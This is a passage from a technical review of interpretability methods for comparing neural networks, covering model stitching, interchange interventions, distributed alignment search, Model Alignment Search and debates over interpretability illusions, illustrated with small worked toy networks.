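Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases largely because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class. A linear map can then move each cluster to where the receiver's own activations for some class lie.

Suppose a sender's activations are close to (1, 0) for red images and (0, 1) for green ones, while a receiver's are close to (5, 2) for the digit 0 and (−1, 4) for the digit 1. The matrix with rows (5, −1) and (2, 4) maps red images to the digit 0 and green images to the digit 1. Swapping its columns reverses the pairing. In general, an affine map can send K cluster centres to any K targets if no centre is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. This requires at least K − 1 units. Ten classes therefore need at least nine, and layers in image classifiers usually have far more.

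The map also moves the points around each centre, so the clusters have to be tight. When Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters wider, the stitched MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. They also stitched a greyscale MNIST network to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked at the later joins, although the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

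Moving clusters onto the receiver's own clusters doesn't explain the cases where stitching succeeds at an early layer. The receiver's early activations for real digits contain the digits' outlines. A plain coloured image produces the same activations at every position except near the border, and the stitching layer applies the same map at every position, so the stitching layer cannot produce those outlines. It must therefore produce other activations that happen to lead to the right answer.

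### How far the colour experiments go

The first experiment, on Correlated images, is the fairest test of stitching as researchers use it. It shows that they can't use a low penalty to distinguish a network that uses colour from one that uses shape when both cues predict the label. This doesn't mean that the colour network has lost information about shape.

The usual control, which uses untrained senders, would also have led a researcher to conclude that the task was too easy to show what the sender had learned. Untrained senders also beat the Digit receiver's own accuracy on Correlated images, and on plain colours an untrained sender reached 100% at every join. Smith and colleagues reply that these results support their explanation, since colours stay well separated after passing through random weights.

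In the experiments with plain colours, clustered noise and bird song, the stitching layer learns a task that the receiver never learned, and the experimenter decides which class goes with which. Smith and colleagues designed the experiments this way to rule out leaks. Plain colours and noise contain nothing about digits, so these experiments prove that high stitched accuracy is possible without any shared information about the input. They don't show how often this happens when two networks have learned the same task from the same photographs, as in Bansal and colleagues' work. The ImageNet and Stylized networks come closest to that situation, and stitching between them worked in only one direction.

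*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines functional similarity more narrowly, as having the same information about the label, and argues that showing it requires stitching to work well in both directions. On the Correlated images, the colour and shape networks can satisfy this definition because either cue determines the label. Stitching can therefore be a reasonable test of whether two representations are equally useful for a task, but it doesn't show which cues they contain.

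Smith and colleagues also question whether stitching can show that one representation is better than another. On Correlated images, the Colour-Only sender raised the Digit receiver's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, but the Digit sender raised the Colour-Only receiver's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. The usual reasoning implies that each representation is better than the other. Stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so some of the gain comes from the stitching layer adapting to the new images. A negative penalty is therefore evidence for a better sender only if accuracy rises more than it does with self-stitching.

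### Stitching distant layers

Earlier comparisons between layers at different depths had raised doubts about high stitched accuracy. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other. They expected high accuracy only between layers at similar relative depths. But a sender's layer worked well in almost any receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, even a very distant one. Stitching early layers into late ones did not work.

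Hernandez and colleagues suggest two main explanations. The first is that late layers may still contain everything the receiver needs, either because they preserve the details of the image or because only the class matters in the end. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitching layer may produce unrealistic activations that trigger the right answer. To test the hacking hypothesis, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. The distance was usually larger after task-loss matching than after direct matching, but not by the many orders of magnitude they had predicted, so they considered the result inconclusive.

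Balogh and Jelasity also stitched layers within a single network. Joining a layer to itself needs no change, so no other layer should do better. In the ResNet-18s and ViT-Ti transformers from their layer-identification test, they counted how often a layer was most similar to itself. The table also gives the scores for identifying layers between two networks.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
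|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance between activations | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |

Task-loss matching started from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is stitched to itself. Training on the task then resulted in higher similarity scores for other layers.

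### Activations that the receiver doesn't normally produce

To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity built a detector for out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those the receiver produces on real images. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier to predict an image's class from the receiver's own activations at that layer. A classifier of this kind assigns every activation an energy,

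E = −log Σ exp(zₖ),

where zₖ is its output for class k before conversion to probabilities. They then fine-tuned the classifier to give low energy to activations from CIFAR-10 images and high energy to activations from an unrelated set of random images.

Balogh and Jelasity passed the stitched activations through the same classifier and used AUC to measure how well energy separated them from the receiver's own activations. An AUC of 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly separated. After task-loss matching, AUC was often close to 1, even where the stitched network was highly accurate. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. In the vision transformers and in the late layers of the ResNets, even corresponding layers often gave out-of-distribution activations. After direct matching, stitched accuracy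 was high only when the activations looked normal.

This is better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than the distances. But the detector is a whole network trained to detect unusual activations, so it may respond to differences that don't affect the receiver's output. On the four inputs used earlier, network A's hidden activations are always 1 or −1. Stitching C into A by mapping s to (s, 0) produces (2, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, 0). A never produces these activations itself, but its output layer still returns the right sum. Unfamiliar activations are a reason to distrust a low penalty, but they don't prove that the sender lacks the relevant information.

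### Direct matching and functional latent alignment

Smith and colleagues stitched a colour network into a digit network and tried to solve the problem by restricting the stitching layer with a penalty on its weights. A mild penalty made no difference, and a penalty strong enough to break the stitch also damaged the colour network's stitch to itself.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. With this method, each layer always scored as most similar to itself, and stitched accuracy tracked the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 across their tests. However, direct matching gives lower stitched accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from stitching layers trained to match activations, even after 30 passes through the data, whereas four passes of training on the task loss reached about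 90%.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, think direct matching may have looked worse than it is, because Balogh and Jelasity fitted each map to only 100 images. They also propose an alternative, functional latent alignment, which compares activations at the join and at the receiver's later layers. If gₗ(x) is the receiver's activation at layer l, and hₗ(x) is the stitched network's, the stitching layer minimizes the average over inputs of

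Σₗ cₗ ‖hₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖ / ‖gₗ(x)‖,

where the sum runs from the join to the last layer before the output, and the weights cₗ are normally equal. Errors that grow in later layers therefore count for more than in direct matching. The labels and the receiver's final output play no part, which leaves fewer ways to succeed by exploiting the task.

In one test, Athanasiadis and colleagues added a small, class-specific marker to each image while fitting the stitching layer. Neither network had encountered these markers. When the layer was fitted by task-loss matching, it learned to use the markers, and accuracy on clean images fell. Direct matching and functional latent alignment preserved accuracy on clean images, but layers fitted by either method still used markers at fixed locations when the join was deep and the networks had learned different tasks.

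With functional latent alignment, late layers also worked well when stitched into much earlier receiver layers, and the pattern became stronger as the objective included more of the receiver's later layers. So the asymmetry Hernandez and colleagues found is probably not just an artefact of training on labels. Late layers seem to keep the information the receiver needs, even if task-loss matching puts it in an unusual form. Athanasiadis and colleagues suggest averaging the scores for both directions, which was enough to identify each layer correctly within a single network.

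None of this separates colour from shape if the two always occur together. A colour network's clusters still correspond to a digit network's, and a stitching layer can match them without using the labels. A later version of the paper therefore changes the images as well. For each training image, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the join are nearly the same as for the original. The new image contains whatever the sender responds to and may contain little else. The stitching layer has to match the receiver's response to this new image.

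If the sender responds only to colour, the new image must have the right colour but need not contain a recognizable digit. A digit network's response to it then has no consistent relation to the original digit, so no map from the sender's activations can recover the digit. This method, called invariance-aware stitching, works only with objectives that use the receiver's response. Training on the true labels brings the problem back, because the labels stay the same however the receiver responds to the image.

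When networks relied on different information, agreement with the receiver's output dropped more sharply under invariance-aware stitching than under standard stitching. Invariance-aware stitching also largely prevented the use of markers. It showed that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary networks, which standard stitching had missed.

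These results are promising, but they cover only image classifiers, and there is no independent standard of similarity to check them against. The generated images are also imperfect substitutes. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, an image and its substitute could diverge noticeably in later layers of the same network. A receiver may respond erratically to images that look like noise, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it uses different information.

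### What a failed stitch shows

A failed stitch shows that one training run did not find a good map. When Smith and colleagues connected clustered noise to an early layer of a VGG19 classifier, accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80%, depending only on the stitching layer's starting weights. The failure to stitch the Stylized network into the ImageNet network has a simpler explanation. The Stylized network is only 56% accurate on stylized images, so its representation probably doesn't separate the classes well enough for any receiver to reach 76%.

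Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two layers are not functionally similar. The argument has some force, because the method is free to use unnatural activations, which makes a failure more informative. But it holds only if training came close to the best available map, and Mai and colleagues' experience with early joins gives reason to doubt that it did. Direct matching with an affine map avoids this search problem, but it can miss a more useful map.

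A stitching failure is more convincing if it persists across several starting points and learning rates, if self-stitching succeeds at the same join, and if a linear classifier can read the classes from the sender's layer. At the last join, training a plain affine map cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, even with task-loss matching. But if stitching fails there, it is usually because no linear classifier can separate the classes in the sender's last layer, which a researcher could discover without a receiver.

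## Interchange interventions: swapping internal values to test causal roles

Stitching cannot distinguish a network that uses colour from one that uses shape if every digit has its own colour, but testing the networks on inputs that break the link between colour and shape can. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which each digit's ink hue tracked its size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones. More images of the original kind would not have revealed this, because the edited combinations never occur in them.

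An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the values that part takes on another input. This can create a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces, and the output then shows what the replaced part contributes.

### The test step by step

1. Write a causal model of the task. This is a small program with input variables, intermediate variables and an output, plus a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones.
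2. Align each intermediate variable with a part of the network, such as a group of units in one layer.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
4. Run the causal model on the source and record the value of one variable. Then run the model on the base, but hold that variable at the recorded value. The output is the prediction.
5. Do the same in the network. Record the aligned part's activations on the source, then overwrite that part with them while the network processes the base.
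6. Check whether the network's output agrees with the prediction, and repeat the test on many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; H ← s) = C(b; V ← s)].

The sum runs over a set D of base and source pairs (b, s). N(b; H ← s) is the network's output on the base when part H is set to its source value, and C(b; V ← s) is the causal model's output on the base when variable V is set to its source value. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

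The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, the relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts the effect of interventions on a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

τ(L(x; I ← i)) = H(τ(x); τ(I ← i)),

where L is the network, H is the causal model, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the causal model's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the causal model. Large networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers use IIA to measure how nearly they do.

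### Testing A, B and C

Suppose the causal model stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables and then adds them. The base input is (1, 2), the source input is (4, 0), and the variable under test is x₁. The causal model takes x₁ = 4 from the source and keeps x₂ = 2 from the base, so it predicts 6. This pair is a good test because 6 differs from the ordinary outputs, which are 3 for the base and 4 for the source.

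The last column of the table gives IIA over all 16 ordered pairs of the four inputs used earlier, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Network | Part swapped | Hidden activations before and after | Output (prediction: 6) | IIA on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first unit | (1, 2) → (4, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| B | first unit | (3, −1) → (4, −1) | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | direction (1, 1)/√2 | (3, −1) → (6, 2) | 6 | 1 |
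| C | its only unit | 3 → 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The network scores an IIA of 0.5 here even without an intervention, because x₁ is the same in the base and the source for half of the pairs. This baseline drops to 0 if we count only the pairs where the swap should change the output.

B fails the test when we swap single units, but it passes when we swap the component of its activations along the direction (1, 1)/√2. That component is ((x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂))/√2 = √2x₁, and the component along the perpendicular direction is √2x₂, so swapping the first changes only x₁. The new activations, (6, 2), are the ones B produces for the input (4, 2). C has no such direction, because it has only one unit and we can swap either all of its activation or none of it.

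These results depend on the causal model. Suppose its only intermediate variable is the sum x₁ + x₂, so that the prediction is always the source's output. C's unit now passes on every pair, and so does B's first unit. A passes too if we swap the direction (1, 1)/√2, which changes its activations from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2.5) and its output to 4. But A doesn't add its inputs until the output layer. Once we allow swaps along any direction, every test that A passes has a counterpart that B passes, and we can no longer tell that they add at different points. We can still tell both of them from C. (B's pass on x₁ is also open to question, because the direction (1, 1)/√2 includes the second unit, which B's output layer ignores.)

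The size of the swapped part also affects what a swap reveals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes swaps of a language model's whole activation vector at the position where it predicts the next token. At layers 0 to 2, the output never followed the source. At the best layer, it followed the source 92% to 98% of the time in models with more than 160 million parameters. Such a swap can locate the layer by which the answer has reached that position, but it reveals little about how the model computed it.

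### Distributed alignment search

In a layer with hundreds of units, nobody can guess the right direction by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, learns it by gradient descent:

1. Freeze the network, and choose a layer and the number of dimensions, k, to assign to the variable.
2. Use the causal model to create training examples. Each consists of a base, a source and the output that the causal model predicts after the swap.
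3. Start with an orthogonal matrix R, and use it to rotate the layer's activations on the base and the source.
4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
5. Adjust R to reduce the cross-entropy loss between the network's output and the predicted output.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until training converges, then measure IIA, preferably on new pairs.

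If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones in the k chosen positions and zeros elsewhere, the swap produces

h′ = R⁻¹((I − D)Rh_b + DRh_s).

For B, taking k = 1 and letting R have the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 gives the successful swap in the table.

Later versions relax some of these choices. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in Llama, uses a method that learns only the k directions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for k with a mask learned along with the rotation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) takes the expected answers from the frozen network itself, so it needs no labelled counterfactual examples. On a standard interpretability benchmark, this method did about as well as supervised alignment.

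Another option is to replace the rotation with a general invertible map, as in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). In B′, the copy of B whose second unit is ten times smaller, no single direction passes the test for x₁ because the two units contribute unequally. An invertible map could enlarge the second unit first, and the swap would then work as it does in B.

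### A network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if w = x and y = z, or if w ≠ x and y ≠ z. The researchers represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer ReLU network, which solved the task perfectly even for vectors that were not in its training data.

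They then compared three causal models. The first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. The second has only the left-hand equality as an intermediate variable. The third stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the last step. All three give the right answers, so the network's ordinary behaviour can't be used to choose between them. The table shows IIA for a network with 16 units per layer and an intervention size of 8.

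| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These scores are the best of three training runs, measured on the training pairs. The network seems to compute both equalities by the first layer. The scores probably fall after that because the network has begun to merge the two equalities into a single answer. A search through groups of individual units reached only 0.60 at layer 1, so looking only at units would have missed most of this structure.

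Even a perfect score does not show what the swapped subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation to look for the first object's identity inside the subspace for the left equality. IIA was 0.51, about chance, which suggests that the subspace encodes the equality relation rather than the objects' identities.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues used a version fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". At layer 9, the subspace for the relation between the two words had an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation recovered the identity of the word with an IIA of 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words separately, although it had appeared to store their relation. Similarly, swapping both hidden units of Network A passes the test for x₁ + x₂, although the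 units hold x₁ and x₂ separately.

### Testing two networks against one causal model

One way to compare two networks is to test both against the same causal model. If both have high IIA, they share an algorithm at that model's level of detail, even if the aligned parts are in different layers. This method doesn't require the networks to have the same architecture or their units to be matched.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compares BERT with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. Both had learned to judge the logical relation between sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The causal model works up from smaller phrases to larger ones, and one of its variables is the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences.

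For each causal-model variable and each candidate location in a network, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap between two members, in either direction, gave the output the causal model predicted. On such a set, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network. At least one swap in the set also had to change the predicted output, which excludes sets where leaving the network unchanged would pass the test.

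BERT had a sizeable set of this kind for almost every variable, while the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller. This is good evidence that BERT uses the phrase structure on part of the data. It is weaker evidence about networks that behave the same, because BERT's test accuracy was 88.5% and the BiLSTM's was only 46.3%.

The experiment also shows why swaps are useful. Classifiers trained on BERT's activations could read the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps gave the predicted result at only a few. The best location was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase.

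The approach depends on someone proposing the right causal model. Sun and Toneva point out that researchers usually choose candidates ad hoc, that it may be unclear how to write one for a complex task, and that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement the algorithm. When there are several candidates, it makes sense to choose swaps for which they predict different results. Khanzadeh and colleagues automate this choice for image edits. After each edit, they discard the candidates that the result contradicts, and they stop when no permitted edit can distinguish the rest. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee holds only if the initial candidates include the correct model.

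Sun and Toneva propose a method that needs no written algorithm and can show that two networks differ, though not what either one does. They create variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, so the variants should keep the same algorithm. They then check whether each network is more similar to its own variants than to the other network, using a similarity index that allows linear maps. The score is near 1 if there is no consistent difference and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants. Among their hand-written networks for detecting permutations, the score averaged 0.43 between sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

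### Swapping activations between networks

The other way to compare networks is to copy source activations from one into the other. This is simplest when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because their units still largely correspond. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes running a base model and a specialized version on the same input, then copying one component's activations from the specialized model into the base model to see whether they restore the specialized behaviour.

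Swapping activations between separately trained models requires a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Patchscopes* (2024) reports that an affine map between two models of the same family let the larger model decode information from the smaller one's activations, with a precision of up to 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. This method is similar to stitching and has the same weakness, because the map can use information that the smaller model does not use.

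Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines stitching with DAS to address this. Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns one matrix Qᵢ for each network i, which is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a number. The matrices turn the networks' activations into a shared set of coordinates, where a chosen variable occupies the same positions in every network. To transfer the variable from network j to network i, MAS computes

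h′ᵢ = Qᵢ⁻¹((I − D)Qᵢhᵢ + DQⱼhⱼ),

where hᵢ holds network i's activations on the base, hⱼ holds network j's activations on the source, and D selects the variable's coordinates. (If the networks have different widths, D is padded or trimmed to fit.) The matrices minimize the average loss over all ordered pairs of the n networks:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(fᵢ(h′ᵢ), y).

Here fᵢ is the rest of network i, and y is the output that should follow the swap. The sum includes i = j, where both sets of activations come from the same network. Those swaps push the matrices to separate the activity that affects a network's behaviour from the activity that doesn't. Grant reports the IIA of the worst direction, so a high IIA in one direction can't hide a low one in the other.

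For A and B, an exact solution is to leave A's activations unchanged and multiply B's by the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), so that both become (x₁, x₂). Replacing x₁ in B's run on (1, 2) with x₁ from A's run on (4, 0) makes B return 6, and swaps in every other direction work equally well. C fails the test for x₁ because even a swap between two of its own runs can't change x₁ alone.

MAS can also treat everything that affects a network's output as a single variable, as many of Grant's comparisons do. A and C match perfectly on that version of the test, as they did in stitching. Testing the more specific variable instead reveals that C has lost x₁.

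### What the method adds to stitching

A stitching layer replaces the receiver's whole activation vector and needs to find only one suitable set of activations for each output. MAS replaces part of the vector and keeps the rest from the base, so the transferred part has to work with whatever else the receiver was representing. The maps also have to work in both directions.

Grant compared the methods on GRUs, recurrent networks that carry a state from one token to the next. The networks had learned to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. DAS and MAS could transfer the behaviour with as few as four dimensions, while stitching was almost perfect with a map of rank 2. According to Grant, this is because stitching can draw on activity that the sender doesn't use and can ignore variation in the receiver. For example, B never uses its second unit, but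 a stitching layer could still supply x₁ − x₂ from that unit to a network that needs it.

MAS also requires only n maps to compare n networks, whereas stitching them in both directions requires n(n − 1). If the swap covers the whole layer, the learned matrices can be combined into ordinary stitching maps.

Interchange interventions differed most clearly from similarity indices in a comparison of GRUs with two-layer transformers trained on the counting task. All the networks were more than 99.99% accurate. CKA and RSA suggested some similarity between their hidden states, but IIA was low. Earlier work had found that the transformers recount the tokens at each step, while the GRUs carry the count in their state. So overwriting the transformer's state at one position doesn't change the count it uses later. The low IIA reflects a real difference in mechanism, but only for swaps at a single position.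 Grant also describes a stepwise version that swaps the activations at every position up to a chosen point, which can transfer information between networks that recount at each step.

GRUs trained on the same task from different seeds aligned well. Their input embeddings had looked rather different under RSA, but much of that difference came from using rank correlation. With Pearson correlation, the RSA score rose almost to its maximum.

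Other comparisons used GRUs trained on different tasks, such as producing a count modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a single count variable in each of these networks, but MAS transferred it less well between tasks than within one, so the networks seem to encode the number differently. In a GRU trained on arithmetic, the variable for the number of remaining operations aligned well with the count in the counting networks, while the running total aligned less well, even for the same range of numbers. A stitching penalty for the whole layer would not have distinguished these two variables.

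Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or non-toxic text. Toxic models aligned better with each other than with non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models did not align significantly better with each other than with toxic ones. The result is therefore at most a first step towards detecting toxicity by comparing a model with known ones.

Another variant is for networks that researchers can record but not control, such as brains. For swaps into the inaccessible network, it replaces the behavioural loss with one that trains the swapped activations to resemble recorded ones that carry the desired value. In tests where Grant treated one GRU as inaccessible, this variant worked better than stitching, but confirming that still required intervening on that GRU.

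MAS does not guarantee that the transferred subspace contains only activity that the networks use. Swaps within each network and a small subspace both encourage this, but it can still fail. For example, the swap that transfers x₁ into B passes in every direction, yet it works by reading a unit that has no effect on B's output.

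## When an intervention test passes for the wrong reason

Network B passed the test for x₁ when we swapped the direction (1, 1)/√2, although its output layer reads only its first hidden unit, x₁ + x₂. In that example, B's hidden activations are (3, −1) on the base and (4, 4) on the source, so the source values are higher by 1 in the first unit and 5 in the second. The swap adds the average of those differences, 3, to both units, which raises the output from 3 to the predicted 6. Only 0.5 of that increase comes from the first unit's own difference. The other 2.5 is copied into the first unit from the second, which has no effect on the output when B runs normally.

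If we delete the second unit, B still returns the right sum for every input, but it becomes identical to C and fails the test. More generally, suppose a linear network returns x₁ + x₂ and its hidden activations are any invertible linear map of the inputs. If we undo the map, replace x₁ and reapply the map, we get the activations for the new pair of inputs, so the output always matches the prediction. With such maps, a pass shows only that the hidden layer keeps both addends and that the network adds correctly. It doesn't show that B keeps the addends separate until the output layer, as A does.

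### Mixing an unused direction with an inactive one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how similar copying can mislead DAS, the method that learns which direction to swap. They build a misleading direction from two perpendicular parts:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2.

Activity along the disconnected part differs between base and source but cannot affect the output. The dormant part can affect the output, but activity along it hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Swapping activity along either part alone therefore barely changes the output. Swapping along their sum also moves the activations along the dormant part, by an amount set by the difference between base and source in the disconnected part.

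Their smallest example has hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), so it returns x. Replacing the activations' component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 in a run where x = 1 with the component from a run where x = 5 changes the activations to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to have replaced x, but the third unit, which normally carries x to the output, is still 1.

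Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob passed the salt to", where the correct name is the one that occurs only once. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They compared a feed-forward layer, which an earlier analysis had found mattered little to the task, with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

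The middle column of the table gives the average fall in the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. If the fall is above 100%, the average log-odds favor the wrong name.

| Part swapped at layer 8 | Fall in log-odds | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
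| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on activity that the layer's output weights map to zero. These weights map at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so the layer has many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They expect most feed-forward layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream to contain misleading directions. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

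### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction look bad. In the three-unit example, the third unit undisputedly carries x, and swapping it alone changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues subtract the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero, the output reaches only 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the good direction looks worse.

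Wu and colleagues don't rescale the shortened direction to unit length. They expect rescaling to increase the loss. In this example, though, it restores the full effect for both directions, so the check still doesn't distinguish them.

Network A supports their point too. Its first unit holds x₁ and its output layer reads that unit, but removing the ignored part of the unit's direction leaves (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along this remaining direction gives 4 instead of 6, so the check rejects x₁ in A just as it does in B. We can say that A uses x₁ and B doesn't only if we treat individual units as meaningful parts. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their three-unit example are arbitrary in this way. In GPT-2 they rely on the boundaries between whole components, which they consider meaningful because attention heads and feed-forward layers seem to do different jobs.

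The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues got similar numbers, with about 70% of answers switched in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, but they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. A large fall in log-odds can leave every answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to one signal, so three shifts of this size could together change the answer. They concede that the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that this happens in every such layer.

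Makelov and colleagues also reported misleading directions for facts, such as one that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger here than for the experiment on names, which was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates. Each fact direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it need only support the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer" and may not work for any other pair.

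### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
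- At every layer, each possible output results from some set of activations.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables a separate place.
- The network solves the task.

The argument resembles the one for B. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the predicted output. The argument does not apply to network C, which fails the second condition. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give an activation of 0, so no map can recover x₁.

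A perfect map may exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps made from reversible neural networks, first on Geiger and colleagues' hierarchical equality task. IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell in the third layer when the map was a rotation, but was close to perfect in all three layers with the more powerful map. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the map. The most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA on an untrained network. IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was still too small.

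They repeated the test with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, on the same kind of name task as Makelov and colleagues. The causal model had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. So the theorem's fifth condition isn't necessary in practice.

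If two networks both reach high IIA with maps this powerful, the result is almost no evidence that they share an algorithm, since two untrained networks could do the same. Linear maps were more informative, because their IIA roughly followed the largest model's accuracy during training and approached 100% only at the end. This is a practical reason to restrict the map, but Sutter and colleagues couldn't find a principled one. Some features may be nonlinear, and a linear map would miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

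Testing on new inputs can also expose a false pass. The nonlinear maps had low IIA when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing only on new combinations of familiar names would not have revealed this failure.

### More than one explanation can pass

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation within the classes they considered. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

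One approach was to list the network's circuits, keep those that gave the right output for every input on their own, and look for ways to interpret each as a series of logic gates. Many circuits met that standard, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The other approach was to start with two candidate algorithms and search all subsets of neurons for places where the algorithms' variables might be. Each algorithm reached an IIA of 1 in several places.

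The search was exhaustive, so these results can't be due to an optimizer settling on a poor solution. It used groups of neurons, so the results also don't depend on rotations or reversible networks. Network B shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Two of its three sets of hidden units, the first unit alone and both units together, give the right sum. B also passed the earlier tests for the separate addends and for their sum.

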